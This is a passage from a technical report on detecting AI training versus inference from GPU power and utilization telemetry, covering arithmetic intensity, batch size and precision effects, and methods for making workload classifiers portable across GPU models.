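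Most of a neural network's arithmetic takes place in layers that multiply inputs by a table of weights. Suppose the table is *d* by *d* and the batch has *b* inputs, each a row of *d* numbers. Each of the *bd* outputs needs *d* multiplications and about *d* additions, so the layer performs 2*bd*² operations. The GPU reads *d*² weights and *bd* inputs, and writes *bd* outputs. At *p* bytes per number, the intensity is

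2*bd*² / [*p*(*d*² + 2*bd*)].

When *b* is much smaller than *d*, the intensity is roughly 2*b*/*p*. Doubling the batch then doubles the intensity, because the GPU fetches each weight once and uses it for twice as many inputs. For *d* = 4,096 and 16-bit numbers (*p* = 2), the intensity is about 1 operation per byte at a batch of 1, 32 at a batch of 32, and 228 at a batch of 256.

The next table applies the model to that layer at a batch size of 256. The V100 and A100 figures follow from NVIDIA's data sheets. *LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of GPU power recordings, lists the H100 and H200 specifications.

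| Chip | Balance point (operations per byte) | Time for arithmetic | Time to move data | Limit | Batch needed to be compute-bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 SXM2 | 139 | 69 µs | 42 µs | Arithmetic | 149 |
| A100 40 GB | 201 | 28 µs | 24 µs | Arithmetic | 223 |
| H200 | 206 | 8.7 µs | 7.9 µs | Arithmetic | 230 |
| H100 | 295 | 8.7 µs | 11.3 µs | Memory | 345 |

On the V100, this layer would keep the tensor cores busy all the time and the memory busy 61% of the time. On the H100, the memory would be busy all the time and the tensor cores only 77% of the time. The H200 has the same peak arithmetic rate as the H100 but faster memory, so the layer would be compute-bound again. A developer can't predict whether a job will be compute-bound or memory-bound from the chip's generation or the batch size alone.

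These figures assume the peak arithmetic rate and full bandwidth, and real programs reach neither. The layer is close enough to the balance points of the A100 and H200 that it could be memory-bound or compute-bound on either GPU. The comparison between the V100 and H100 is more reliable, since the H100 needs more than twice the V100's batch size to become compute-bound.

### Why intensity doesn't reveal training

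In a language model, *b* is the number of tokens, not passages. During training, eight passages of 1,024 tokens give *b* = 8,192 and an intensity of about 1,640. Prefill also processes many tokens at once. During decoding, each request contributes one token per step, so 32 simultaneous requests give an intensity of only about 32. *Understanding Efficiency* (2026) likewise reports that decoding is memory-bound at small batch sizes regardless of model size, while prefill is memory-bound only for very short inputs.

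Rahman and Tajdari tested whether training can be detected by its high intensity on an H100 NVL. They compared a reference set of 32-bit training runs with 286 configurations of other work, chosen as difficult cases.

| Kind of work | Configurations | Relation to training's range |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model prefill | 115 | 32-bit prefill almost exactly matches training |
| ResNet inference | 95 | Enters the range as the batch grows |
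| Language-model decoding | 30 | Stays memory-bound |
| Vision-transformer inference | 19 | Enters the range with a single image |
| Reduced-precision ResNet-50 and GPT-2 | 18 | Precision shifts the intensity |
| ResNet-50 forward pass alone | 9 | Same forward arithmetic as training, with no learning |

Of the 286 configurations, 101 (35.3%) fell inside training's range. A rule that flags the whole range would flag all 101, and a narrower rule would miss some training runs. The configurations were difficult cases, so 35.3% isn't an estimate of the false-alarm rate on ordinary inference.

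The formula shows why the overlap is so large. Training adds a backward pass, which performs two more multiplications for each layer, one to work out how the layer's inputs affect the error and one to do the same for its weights. Each takes 2*bd*² operations and moves one *d*-by-*d* table and two *b*-by-*d* tables, as the forward pass does. Training the layer therefore takes three times the arithmetic and memory traffic of inference, so the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic stays the same.

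The intensity range for training also changes with precision. The example layer has an intensity of 114 with 32-bit numbers and 228 with 16-bit numbers, so a range based on 32-bit training may not fit a 16-bit training job. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that a classifier must also use patterns over time.

### Measured effects of batch size

Enskat and Wiesner (2026), in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation*, measured almost 3,000 training runs of language models on six GPUs. They recorded power and the share of the chip's peak arithmetic rate that each run achieved. These are their averages for the smallest and largest batches:

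| GPU | Power, batch 1 | Power, batch 128 | Share of peak, batch 1 | Share of peak, batch 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 | 189 W | 307 W | 0.4% | 28.1% |
| NVIDIA L40 | 200 W | 315 W | 0.4% | 31.8% |
| NVIDIA L4 | 63 W | 70 W | 0.5% | 22.3% |
| NVIDIA Quadro RTX 5000 | 111 W | 201 W | 0.8% | 35.5% |
| NVIDIA RTX 4070 Ti | 97 W | 169 W | 0.3% | 14.9% |
| AMD MI210 | 72 W | 148 W | 1.2% | 44.3% |

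The same increase in batch size doubles the power draw on the MI210 but adds only 7 W on the L4, which draws nearly its full 72 W under any load. On the NVIDIA cards, utilization rises from 40–55% at a batch size of 1 to about 90%. On the MI210, it is 100% at every batch size because AMD's counter only measures whether the chip is active.

Enskat and Wiesner found that setting the passage length to 512 or 2,048 tokens made no measurable difference to power, although the longer setting should require at least four times the arithmetic. The passages were probably much shorter than either setting. With the attention method they used, 128 passages of 2,048 tokens would need 12.9 GB for one table in one layer of the smallest GPT-2, which is more than the RTX 4070 Ti's total memory of 12 GB. If the passages were short, a batch of 1 contained few tokens, and the roofline model predicts the very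 low arithmetic rates.

Batch size and precision also change how power relates to arithmetic activity. A single straight line for each GPU predicted power from the share of peak arithmetic with an average error of about 10%. Separate lines for each combination of batch size and precision reduced the error to about 1%, but each combination contains only three models, and a line fits three points fairly easily, so the improvement is less impressive than it looks. Even so, one card can draw different amounts of power at the same level of arithmetic activity. This matters for Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, which uses the ratio of power to utilization as a feature.

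When a GPU serves a language model, the batch is the number of requests in progress. *The 1/W Law* (2026) gives a curve for an H100, based on measurements at batches of 1 and 128:

power in watts = 300 + 300 / (1 + *e*^−(log₂ *b* − 4.2)).

Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, found that an H100 draws 72.5 W when idle and 696 W in a stress test. Their power curve gives 304 W for one request, 450 W for 18 and 583 W for 128, so changing only the number of requests can shift the card's power draw by almost half of that range. The paper describes 18 requests as the point where power levels off, but on this curve, power at 18 requests is only about halfway between the values for one and 128.

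The curve doesn't fit every model. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), raising the batch size from 1 to 64 on an H100 cut the energy per token by a factor of 43 to 47. The larger batch can produce at most 64 times as many tokens per second, so power could have risen at most about 1.5 times, while the curve gives 1.8.

The effect also depends on the chip. Wang and colleagues fitted a formula to 253 serving runs, with a median error of 2.7%. For a model with 8 billion parameters and typical short prompts, it implies that going from 1 to 256 requests raises power from about 310 to 400 W on an A100 and from about 440 to 650 W on an H100. The increase in watts is more than twice as large on the newer H100.

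An operator usually doesn't control how many requests arrive. Wang and colleagues replayed steady and bursty traffic to the same model on two H200s. Both cards stayed near their power limits under steady traffic, but their combined draw switched between about 280 W and 1,100 W when traffic was bursty. Operators may also start changing the batch size to help regulate the electricity grid's voltage, as *GPU-to-Grid* (2026) proposes.

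Input length also changes a job's power signature. With 2,048-token prompts, an H200 with a 700 W limit drew at least 681 W 95% of the time. Shorter prompts produced regular dips as groups of requests finished and new ones began. A classifier that labels all steady, near-maximum power as training would mislabel the server with long prompts.

Batch size can change the shape of a power trace even when average power hardly changes. *Energy Consumption in Parallel Neural Network Training* (2025) describes training FourCastNet, a weather-forecasting network, with four examples per GPU on four GPUs and with one example per GPU on sixteen. Dividing the reported energy by GPU-hours gives per-GPU averages of 274 W and 282 W, respectively, on H100s, and 216 W and 209 W on A100s. Power varied over a narrower range with the smaller batch. Some of that difference may come from the larger number of GPUs,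 which have to exchange more data.

Average power was much more sensitive to batch size in the ResNet experiment, probably because its images were only 32 pixels square, while a single FourCastNet example is a detailed map of global weather that takes a lot of computation to process. Batch size is therefore of little use to a classifier without information about the examples in the batch.

### What a change of precision does

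Using fewer bits per number reduces the amount of data to move and, on chips with suitable tensor cores, speeds up arithmetic. BF16 is a 16-bit format that covers the same range of magnitudes as a 32-bit floating-point number but keeps fewer significant digits.

| Format | Bytes per number in memory | Tensor-core support in data-center GPUs begins with |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 4 | None; general cores only |
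| TF32 | 4 | A100 |
| FP16 | 2 | V100 |
| BF16 | 2 | A100 |
| FP8 | 1 | H100 |
| FP4 | 0.5 | B200 |

The V100's tensor cores accept only FP16, so the example layer runs on the general cores in FP32 and on the tensor cores in FP16. Switching from FP32 to FP16 cuts the arithmetic time from 547 microseconds to 69. The job runs eight times as fast, and memory traffic occupies 61% of the time instead of 15%.

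Halving the bytes per number by switching between two tensor-core formats doubles a layer's intensity, but it usually doubles the chip's peak rate and balance point as well. The layer then stays on the same side of the balance point and takes half as long.

Many jobs described as FP8 or 4-bit use the smaller format only to store weights. Wang and colleagues found that storing weights in 8 or 4 bits reduced average power by up to 20% on the H100 and H200 but increased it by up to 15% on the A100. The A100 has no FP8 tensor cores, so the serving software converts FP8 weights to 16 bits during every multiplication, while the H200 multiplies in FP8 directly. If a classifier learned the A100's pattern, power on the newer cards would change in the opposite direction from that pattern.

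Batch size also matters here. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared FP8 and BF16 versions of language models at equal batch sizes. The table shows the paper's median changes when FP8 replaced BF16. The last column is the energy change divided by the time change, which only approximates the effect on power because the inputs are medians.

| Batch size | Energy per token | Time between tokens | Implied power |
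|---|---|---|---|
| 8–16 | +30% | +7% | +21% |
| 17–64 | +1% | −12% | +15% |
| 65–256 | −11% | −11% | No change |

With small batches, FP8 leaves more of the GPU's arithmetic capacity unused and adds the work of converting and rescaling numbers. The implied 15% rise at medium batches conflicts with the fall that Wang and colleagues measured on the H100 and H200 with 32 requests. The two groups used different models and numbers of GPUs, so both results may be right. A developer can't correct for FP8 by multiplying power by a fixed factor.

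Training shows a similar reversal. In *Characterizing Compute-Communication Overlap in GPU-Accelerated Distributed Deep Learning* (2025), moving a small GPT-3 model from FP32 to FP16 on H100s cut peak power from 1.2 times TDP to half of TDP. But for larger models and batches, FP16 raised peak power because the GPUs spent more time computing and exchanging data at the same time. Using TF32 tensor cores for a 6.7-billion-parameter model also raised peak power, from 0.95 to 1.42 times TDP.

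Published energy savings can overstate how much lower precision changes a job's power telemetry. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that FP8 used 27% less GPU energy than BF16 across 28 pairs of models. In *TokenPowerBench* (2025), FP8 cut the energy of Llama 3 405B from about 45 to 32 kilojoules per batch. But throughput also rose from about 48 to 63 tokens per second, which implies that most of the saving came from finishing sooner and that average power fell by only about 7%.

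Utilization doesn't depend simply on the number of bits either. *Understanding the Performance and Power of LLM Inferencing on Edge Accelerators* (2025) reports that a small accelerator for use outside data centers had about 60% GPU utilization with 8-bit integers and 100% with 4-bit integers.

### Timing and memory

Precision changes the timing of a job's cycles, so it also affects shape features. When Wang and colleagues served a 14-billion-parameter model on an H100 limited to 575 W, one group of requests replaced another every 6.9 seconds with BF16 weights, 4.8 seconds with FP8 and 4.6 seconds with 4-bit weights. Average power was 554, 532 and 498 W, respectively.

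Rahman and Tajdari's features include the correlation of power with its value 5 seconds earlier. Changing the format of the weights lowers average power by 4%, but it also shortens the cycle from 6.9 to 4.8 seconds. If the cycle were smooth, this would raise the correlation from −0.16 to 0.97. Real traces are less regular, so the actual increase would be smaller.

Lower numerical precision shrinks a model's weights but may not lower the job's memory reading. The weights of a 14-billion-parameter model take 28 GB in BF16, 14 GB in FP8 and 7 GB in 4 bits. vLLM, the serving program in many of these studies, reserves most of the card's memory when it starts and uses the space left over from the weights to process requests. The reading for used memory can therefore be the same for all three formats.

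A common 16-bit training method keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights for accuracy. With Adam, a standard optimizer, the weights, gradients and optimizer data take 16 bytes per parameter, the same as in full 32-bit training. The method does reduce the memory needed for intermediate results, which also grows with batch size. Yousefzadeh-Asl-Miandoab, Karimzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *GPU Memory and Utilization Estimation for Training-Aware Resource Management*, found that memory use on an A100 rises in steps as networks grow. If batch size has a similar effect, a small change in it may leave the memory reading the same or move it by a whole step.

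### No score for unseen settings

Rahman and Tajdari report no test on a held-out batch size or number format, and there seem to be no published scores from such tests for other telemetry classifiers either. Rahman and Tajdari's near-perfect results on unseen GPU models, where many of the scripts were familiar, don't show how well a classifier handles a new batch size or format. A user who moves to a card with more memory often raises the batch size too, and may adopt a format that the old card lacked.

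The MIT benchmark can't currently support such a test because its labels identify only the network, not the batch size or precision. Wang and colleagues also note that the wider SuperCloud collection isn't organized around controlled language-model runs with labeled settings.

Their own dataset is better suited. It has 1,788 fine-tuning runs, in which an already trained model is trained further, and 405 serving runs, all with recorded settings. Fine-tuning batches range from 1 to 32 per GPU, and serving weights are in BF16, FP8 or 4-bit integers. A researcher could train a classifier on small batches and BF16 weights, then test it on large batches and FP8.

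Wang and colleagues logged instantaneous power for fine-tuning but a smoothed average for serving. In a simple version of that test, a classifier could therefore separate the two by the smoothing alone and score well at every batch size without learning anything about the jobs. Averaging the fine-tuning traces over about a second before training the classifier would remove most of this difference.

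## Which features and training methods make a classifier more portable?

Pooling training data from many GPU models is the only method with strong direct evidence on labeled GPU jobs. Rescaling the readings and using shape features take less work and should help, but no published test isolates their effect. Two other methods, which are more complex, are adapting the classifier with unlabeled target data and predicting the target's telemetry in advance. The evidence for both comes from other kinds of data or from related tasks.

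### Rescaling the readings

Per-device standardization scales each sensor's readings using that card's own mean and standard deviation instead of those of the training data. To get these statistics, the developer logs each card for a period, perhaps a week, without needing to know which jobs ran. Suppose a V100 averages 150 W with a standard deviation of 70 W, and an H100 averages 350 W with a standard deviation of 160 W. Then 290 W on the V100 and 670 W on the H100 both become 2.0.

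This method also corrects for differences between power sensors. Yang and colleagues found that each card's error is almost perfectly linear, and standardization cancels any linear distortion. But the method assumes that every card ran a similar mix of jobs during the logging period. If one card trained models all week and another served requests all week, both have a standardized average of zero, and the difference in average power between the two kinds of work disappears.

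Dividing power by TDP needs no logging period. It relies on a job drawing the same fraction of TDP on every chip, but the job in the earlier invented example averaged 75% on a V100 and 44% on an H100. Measuring from each card's idle power instead of from zero doesn't close the gap, since the averages become 69% and 34%. Idle power also differs as a share of TDP, at about 10% on an H100 and 23% on an MI300X.

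The developer also has to know the exact version of each card. Cankur and colleagues had to infer from node names whether each of Perlmutter's A100s had 40 or 80 GB before they could compare its memory traffic with its peak bandwidth. The power limit is not an exact ceiling, either. A formula that Wang and colleagues fitted to H200 measurements levels off at 725 W, above the card's 700 W limit.

In *WattGPU*, Fadel Argerich, Fürst and Patiño-Martínez (2026) tested how well the ratio of power to TDP can be predicted on a new chip. They trained a model to predict this ratio using only published specifications of the GPU and the language model, for 42 language models on eight NVIDIA GPUs, including the V100. Where an operator had set a different power limit, they divided power by that limit instead of TDP. The table gives the median error in predicted average power.

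| Method | Full load | Serving occasional requests |
|---|---|---|
| Assume power equals TDP | 4.4% | 190.1% |
| Multiply TDP by a typical load | 4.4% | 26.0% |
| Trained model, new pairing of known GPU and language model | 1.6% | 5.5% |
| Trained model, unseen language model | 2.0% | 6.7% |
| Trained model, unseen GPU | 3.4% | 13.5% |

At full load, most GPUs draw close to their power limit whichever language model is running. The ratio of power draw to limit is then easy to predict on a new GPU, but it is little help in identifying the job. Under lighter load the ratio varies more, and the error in predicting it on an unseen GPU is four times as large.

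An average also discards the peaks and dips in a power trace. Minos, the system that Jain and colleagues built to group GPU programs by power and performance, keeps more of this information in a "power-spike vector":

1. Keep every power reading *P* that is at least half of TDP.
2. Divide each one by TDP to get *r* = *P*/TDP.
3. Split the range from 0.5 to 2.0 into equal bins, 0.1 wide by default, which makes 15 bins.
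4. Record the fraction of the kept readings that falls into each bin.

Minos compares two programs by the cosine distance between their vectors. The distance is 0 if the vectors have the same proportions and 1 if they share no occupied bins.

In an invented example, an MI300X with a TDP of 750 W gives ten power readings: four at 170 W, and one each at 610, 640, 800, 950, 960 and 1,290 W. The four low readings are discarded. Dividing the other six by the TDP gives ratios of 0.81, 0.85, 1.07, 1.27, 1.28 and 1.72, so the vector has 2/6 in the bin starting at 0.8, 1/6 at 1.0, 2/6 at 1.2 and 1/6 at 1.7. Forty readings at 170 W instead of four would give the same vector, so the vector doesn't show how much of the time the card was nearly idle.

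Jain and colleagues found that dividing power by TDP doesn't fully remove the effect of the chip. When they ran the same language model on two AMD cards, power spiked to 450 W on the MI210, which has a TDP of 300 W, and to 1,290 W on the MI300X. They report these spikes as 1.4 and 1.7 times TDP, although 450/300 is 1.5.

If every ratio in the invented example shrank proportionally, so that the highest fell from 1.72 to 1.5, the six readings would move to the bins starting at 0.7, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.5. The original and shifted vectors would share no bin, so their cosine distance would be 1, the same as for two unrelated programs. Real traces have thousands of readings and would overlap more, but cosine distance still treats neighboring bins as unrelated. A distance measure that accounted for how far apart the bins are would tolerate such a shift better.

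The vector also depends on the sensor. Jain and colleagues read the MI300X's energy counter every one or two milliseconds, whereas the A100's power sensor averages over 25 milliseconds. If power is 1.5 times TDP for 5 milliseconds and 0.8 times TDP for the other 20, the A100's reading is 0.94 times TDP, and the spike is not counted in the upper bins.

Jain and colleagues built their power vectors only on the MI300X, so they have no results on transfer between chips. On that chip, they predicted a new program's high-end power from its nearest neighbor with an average error of 4%. This is useful for managing power, but programs with similar power use can be different kinds of jobs. The nearest neighbor of Qwen1.5-MoE, a language model, was MILC, a particle-physics simulation, at a distance of only 0.01. A classifier that used only this vector could easily confuse the two.

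### Leaving out the levels

Rahman and Tajdari propose a two-stage classifier for deployment. The first stage, a random forest, uses all 166 features to identify AI jobs. The second stage classifies those jobs as training or inference, using features such as periodicity and autocorrelation. It omits the means, percentiles, minimums, maximums and ranges of power, memory and clock speed, partly so that it can't overfit to the levels of particular GPUs.

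The first stage keeps the level features because memory use and sustained power help separate AI from other work. This leaves it sensitive to a change of chip, and if it rejects an AI job on a new card, the job never reaches the second stage. The second stage may also depend on levels. The standard deviation and interquartile range aren't on Rahman and Tajdari's list of omitted statistics, and for power both are in watts.

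The paper reports no comparison of the second stage with and without level features. Its good leave-one-GPU-out scores appear to come from a single forest that used all 166 features, so they are not evidence for dropping level features.

Gargiulo and Kulp provide better evidence that a classifier can work without levels, at least on one chip. Their probe responds only to changes in current, so it can't measure a constant level. They made 930 five-second recordings of an H200 running 17 language models and 25 non-AI programs, and calculated 30 features that don't depend on the signal's size. Their classifier was 97% accurate on unseen AI models, compared with 55% for always guessing the most common class.

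Levels would probably have helped less than usual in this experiment, because each language model's inference recordings used the same batch size as training and covered only prompt processing, not the lighter work of generating text. Gargiulo and Kulp say training is distinguished mainly by the optimizer update, when the GPU changes the model's weights. Memory bandwidth probably limits this phase, so it is quieter than the arithmetic before it.

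Features that don't depend on the size of a signal can still depend on its speed. The next table groups the 30 features by how they should change on a hypothetical chip that runs everything twice as fast. The last column is inferred from the features' definitions, since the experiment used only one card.

| Features | Number | On a chip twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the signal's power in each frequency band | 14 | Moves to higher bands |
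| Center and cutoffs of the frequency spectrum | 5 | Change |
| Spread, skewness and entropy of the spectrum | 3 | Stay about the same |
| Repetition rate, switching rate and decay of the repetition | 3 | Change |
| Relative variation, relative peak height, strength of repetition, quiet share, active share of a cycle | 5 | Stay about the same |

About 22 of the 30 features would change. The frequency bands run from 20 Hz to 8 MHz on a logarithmic scale, so if they are equally wide on that scale, each band's upper limit is about 2.5 times its lower limit. The A100 also has 2.5 times the V100's 16-bit throughput. If a job sped up by that factor, its whole spectrum would shift by one band, and a random forest has no way to match the fifth band on one chip to the sixth on another.

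*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) explains that the frequency of a training run's cycle depends on the model's size, the batch size and how the work is divided among GPUs, as well as on the chip. The frequency also drifts during a run, as individual GPUs slow down for minutes or hours and then recover.

A developer can correct for speed by measuring time in training steps instead of seconds. This means estimating the length of a step in each window, then stretching or compressing the trace so that every step has the same length. The correction is complete only if all parts of a step speed up equally. In the earlier invented example, rescaling would align the steps, but GPU work would still fill 75% of each step on the V100 and 38% on the H100.

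It also requires a sensor fast enough to record the cycle. Gargiulo and Kulp still got 94.6% accuracy after reducing their recordings to about 38,000 readings a second, but NVIDIA's own power sensors typically can't capture anything above 5 Hz, and all 14 frequency bands lie above that.

Removing levels also discards useful information. *EnergAIzer* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports two matrix multiplications that took a similar time but drew 54 W and 150 W, because one kept far more of the chip busy. Timing alone couldn't distinguish them. Similarly, an idle card and a card under constant full load both have almost no relative variation. Keeping one coarse level, such as whether average power is above a third of TDP, would separate these cases without relying on exact watts.

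Losing this information probably matters more for telling apart the MIT benchmark's 26 networks than for detecting training. The benchmark's three versions of VGG have the same kinds of layers in different numbers, so memory use and power may be among the main differences in their telemetry.

### Pooling data from many GPU models

Pooling means training one classifier on labeled jobs from many GPU models, which discourages simple rules that fit only one card. For example, the earlier 40 W rule would fail on the training data once it included a datacenter card, and the algorithm would have to find a better rule.

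The new rule might be general, such as one based on how power varies over time. A decision tree can instead identify the GPU model first, for example from its memory clock speed, and then apply a separate power threshold for each model. This second kind of rule would be highly accurate on GPU models in the training data but of little use on a new one. A leave-one-GPU-out test can distinguish the two kinds of rule, unlike a random split, which tests on the same GPU models used in training.

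Rahman and Tajdari's leave-one-GPU-out results suggest that training on several GPU models makes a classifier more portable. Forests trained on eight GPU models were almost perfect on the ninth, while some forests trained on one GPU model scored below 50% on another. But the forests trained on eight GPU models also had, on average, about eight times as many runs to learn from, and those runs came from more programs, so the extra data may explain some of the improvement.

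A fairer comparison would train one forest on about 100 runs from a single GPU model and another on the same number of runs spread over eight models. If the second transferred much better, the variety of hardware would be the reason. Rahman and Tajdari have enough data for this test but don't report one.

Pooling data from different GPU models can mislead a classifier if job type and GPU model are correlated. Rahman and Tajdari couldn't run every job on every card because many didn't fit in memory. For instance, the 152 runs that trained models of 7 to 70 billion parameters across several GPUs needed far more memory than a laptop has. If most jobs on large cards were training and most jobs on small cards were inference, a forest could score well by recognizing the card. The developer can reduce this risk by weighting the data so that each combination of GPU model and job type counts equally,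 but weighting can't supply missing combinations.

Fadel Argerich and colleagues found that power can still be hard to predict on an unseen chip after pooling. For GPUs serving requests, holding out the language model raised the error from 5.5% to 6.7%, while holding out the GPU raised it to 13.5%. In Rahman and Tajdari's study, an unfamiliar program was harder than an unfamiliar chip. But the two tasks differ. Any change in the chip's behavior makes a prediction of watts less accurate, while a two-way label stays correct until the change is large enough to cross the boundary between the classes.

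Fadel Argerich and colleagues also gave their model each GPU's specifications, such as memory bandwidth and release year. A workload classifier could use these and might learn how power thresholds rise with bandwidth instead of memorizing a separate threshold for each card. But with eight or nine GPU models, each specification has at most that many distinct values, so the algorithm could easily find a pattern that exists only by chance.

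### Aligning the source and target without labels

Once the new cluster is running, the developer can collect plenty of telemetry without knowing which jobs produced it. Unsupervised domain adaptation uses this unlabeled data to make the source and target data similar in the features the classifier uses.

Correlation alignment (CORAL), a method from 2016, does this by matching averages and covariances. A common version has four steps:

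1. Calculate the mean *μ*ₛ and covariance matrix *C*ₛ of the source features, and the mean *μ*ₜ and covariance matrix *C*ₜ of the target features.
2. Add a small constant to the diagonal of both matrices so that they can be inverted. (Free and used memory are redundant, so without this step the source matrix may have no usable inverse.)
3. Replace each source window *x* with *x*′ = *μ*ₜ + *C*ₜ^(1/2) *C*ₛ^(−1/2) (*x* − *μ*ₛ).
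4. Train the classifier on the transformed source windows with their original labels, then use it on the target.

Multiplying by *C*ₛ^(−1/2) removes the source's correlations between features, and multiplying by *C*ₜ^(1/2) adds the target's. With a single feature, the formula reduces to matching the mean and standard deviation, which has the same effect as per-device standardization. With several features, CORAL also corrects for changes in how they vary together, such as power rising more steeply with utilization on the new card.

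CORAL therefore has the same weakness as per-device standardization when the mix of jobs differs. In an invented example, half the source windows are training at about 200 W and half are inference at about 100 W, so the best threshold is 150 W. On the target, training averages 400 W and inference 200 W, each with a standard deviation of 30 W. CORAL moves the source's mean, 150 W, to the target's mean, which depends on the mix of jobs, and the threshold moves with it.

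| Training's share of target windows | Threshold after CORAL | Inference labeled as training |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 300 W | Under 0.1% |
| 10% | 220 W | 25% |
| 1% | 202 W | 47% |
| None | 200 W | 50% |

In the last row, CORAL moves the source's training windows to about 230 W, an ordinary level for inference on the target, so it aligns training with the upper half of inference. The result is still better than with the original 150 W threshold, which would label nearly every target window as training, but it is much worse than the result in the first row.

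Adversarial alignment replaces CORAL's fixed formula with neural networks. An encoder converts each window into a new set of features. A classifier predicts the job type from those features, and a discriminator tries to tell whether they came from the source or the target. The developer trains the discriminator to reduce its own error, and trains the encoder and classifier to minimize

(labeling error on the source) − *λ* × (discriminator's error).

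The minus sign means the encoder is trained to make source and target indistinguishable, and *λ* sets the weight of this goal relative to accurate labeling. The encoder isn't limited to shifting and stretching the data, so it can correct for more complicated differences between chips.

A different job mix on the target cluster causes errors here too. If the encoder gives both clusters the same distribution of features, the classifier must label the same share of windows as training on each. Suppose training makes up 50% of windows on the source and 10% on the target. A classifier that is accurate on the source will label 50% of the target's windows as training, so at least 40% of all target windows will get the wrong label.

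Alignment can even swap the classes. Suppose the source is 70% inference and 30% training, and the target is the reverse. An encoder could match the two distributions perfectly by placing the target's training windows where the source's inference windows are. The discriminator could not tell the two apart, but the classifier would mislabel every target window. If the developer knows the target's job mix, reweighting the source data to match it before alignment reduces this risk. Otherwise, even a small labeled sample from the target could reveal the swap.

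Results on other kinds of time series are modest. *Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation of Time Series* (2022) combines adversarial alignment with contrastive techniques. Over 16 source-target pairs, the average score rose from 0.690 without adaptation to 0.723 with the full method, but the score fell on four pairs. A version without the contrastive techniques averaged 0.682, slightly worse than no adaptation, and lowered the score on ten pairs.

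Published gains from domain adaptation may also be too optimistic. *ADATIME* (2022), a benchmark of 11 adaptation methods on five datasets, reports that researchers often choose between models using labeled target data, although the methods are meant for cases without such labels. It also found that methods designed for images, when carefully tuned, are competitive with those designed for time series. No one appears to have published a test of domain adaptation on GPU workload classification.

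Another way to use unlabeled data is to start from a network already trained on a large collection of time series. Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim (2026), in *Random Initialization as a Baseline for Time Series Foundation Models*, measured how much this pretraining helps with classification. They trained simple classifiers on features from seven pretrained networks, keeping the networks' weights fixed, and then did the same with copies of the networks that had random weights.

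Pretraining raised accuracy by an average of only 2.58 percentage points. On the 24 datasets that every method could process, the best pretrained network averaged 73.1%, while three established methods without pretraining averaged 75.2% to 75.4%. These tests used standard datasets, not GPU telemetry, and used the same pretrained weights for every task. Adjusting the weights for each task might have improved the results.

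Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim note that many of these networks also process each sensor separately. This is a drawback for GPU telemetry, where the relation between power and utilization can be more informative than either reading alone.

Models pretrained on computer telemetry might suit the task better, but the existing ones have other purposes. *CENTILE* (2026) uses job logs and traffic records to predict how long supercomputer jobs will run and how much capacity an internet provider will need. *SeT-Diff* (2026) is a step toward general models of supercomputer telemetry. *GPU Behavior Genome* (2025) describes a system that gives each GPU a fingerprint for detecting faults and configuration changes. The fingerprint is supposed to stay stable when the workload changes, so it is designed to exclude much of the information a workload classifier needs. No one seems to have published a test of a pretrained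 time-series model on labeling GPU jobs.

### Predicting the target's telemetry

If the developer has no telemetry from the target, they may be able to use a performance model to create synthetic traces. The developer lists the kernels in each labeled job, predicts how long each kernel would take and how much power it would draw on the new chip, and combines the predictions into a trace. The developer then trains the classifier on these correctly labeled traces.

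Predictions of average power are already fairly accurate. Lee and colleagues measured thousands of kernels on two Ampere cards, the A100 and the A10. Their model divides each kernel into tiles, the blocks of data that the GPU processes together, and works out how long the memory, tensor cores and other parts of the chip are active. It estimates the power that each part adds as

activity × *C* × voltage² × frequency,

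where *C* is a constant fitted to the Ampere measurements. To predict power on another chip, they substitute its specifications, such as memory bandwidth and number of SMs, but keep the fitted constants.

The average power error was 6.7% on the H100 and 12.7% on the L40S, both later-generation cards. Keeping the constants assumes that each operation and data transfer takes the same energy as before. Lee and colleagues suggest that this assumption explains the larger error on the L40S, which uses a different type of memory from the A100 and H100.

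A classifier's features can depend on timing as well as power. In *Forecasting GPU Performance for Deep Learning Training and Inference* (2024), Lee and colleagues also divide kernels into tiles, and they use the chip's physical limits to keep predicted running times realistic on GPUs they have never measured. Their average error was 11% on the A100, one of the cards that supplied their data. An error of that size would noticeably shift a feature based on the frequency of training steps.

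To turn these predictions into telemetry, the developer would also have to put the kernels in order, add the time spent waiting for data, and apply the target sensor's averaging window, which is one second for the H100's default power reading. Utilization can be calculated from the kernels' timing, and memory use often carries over from the source. Temperature depends so heavily on cooling that it would be safer to leave it out. Lee and colleagues' model also doesn't cover communication between GPUs, which causes some of the pauses in large training jobs.

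An error of 6.7% at 600 W is about 40 W, as large as the gap Sinha and colleagues measured between the median power of BERT and ResNet-50 on V100s. Synthetic traces are therefore more promising for detecting training than for identifying individual networks. Training the classifier on many versions of each trace, with power and step time varied by about 10%, would make it rely less on exact values.

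Good results on synthetic data wouldn't show that the method works. Kimpson and colleagues, for example, evaluated their training detector only on simulated power traces, so its accuracy in a real datacenter is unknown. A direct test would predict H100 telemetry from jobs recorded on an A100, train a classifier on the predictions and test it on a real H100. That classifier would have to outperform one trained on the A100 recordings alone. Rahman and Tajdari's forests were already more than 90% accurate for every such pair of datacenter cards. No one seems to have published this comparison.

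## What would retraining and relabeling for a new cluster require?

Before collecting new data for the MIT classifier, a developer has to check whether its labels still describe the jobs on the new cluster. The 26 classes cover image, graph and early language networks, but not decoder language models, which generate text one token at a time. On a cluster that mostly trains or serves decoder models, few jobs would have a correct label, however much new telemetry the developer collected.

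### What happens to the old labels

The developer can keep the classes, add to them or replace them with broader ones.

| Change | Old labels that still apply | New labeled runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the 26 classes | All 26 | Each network on the new chip |
| Add classes, such as decoder language models | All 26, if no new class overlaps them | The new classes, plus the old ones on the new chip |
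| Use training, inference and non-AI | All 26 become "training" | Inference and non-AI work, plus training on the new chip |

Adding classes can make old labels ambiguous. Every labeled job in the MIT data trained a network, so "BERT" there means "training BERT". If the developer adds a class for BERT inference, the old label needs a more specific name, such as "BERT training".

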